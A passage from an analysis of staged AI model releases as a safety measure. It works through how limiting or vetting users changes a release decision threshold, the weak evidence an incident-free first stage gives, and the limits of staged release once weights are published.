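A developer can also release a model to a few users first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. The EU code lists this as an example of a safety measure.

Limiting the number of users doesn't necessarily change the decision. If 5% of the public gets access, and both the benefit and the expected loss fall to 5% of their original size, the limit on *p* is still 1%. The loss may fall by less than that, since a determined attacker needs only one account. Srivastava makes a similar point in one of R-BED's rules, under which a cap on exposure limits scale but leaves the route to harm open.

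Choosing the users carefully can make a big difference. If vetted organisations provide half the benefit of a full release with a hundredth of the expected loss, the limit is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%, and the five-test model passes easily. Anthropic did something like this when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

The first stage can also provide evidence for the next. A stage without incidents would lower *p* from 5.3% to 1% if it had an 82% chance of exposing the capability in a model that had it. That is hard to achieve because vetted users, such as hospitals and banks, have little reason to attempt the attacks that worry the developer. A month without incidents among these users is therefore weak evidence about what a criminal group would achieve with the same model.

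A staged release gives up the chance to prevent the first harm. It relies on the developer noticing misuse and withdrawing access in time, which may work for a slow fraud campaign but not for a biological attack. It also stops working once the developer publishes the model's weights.
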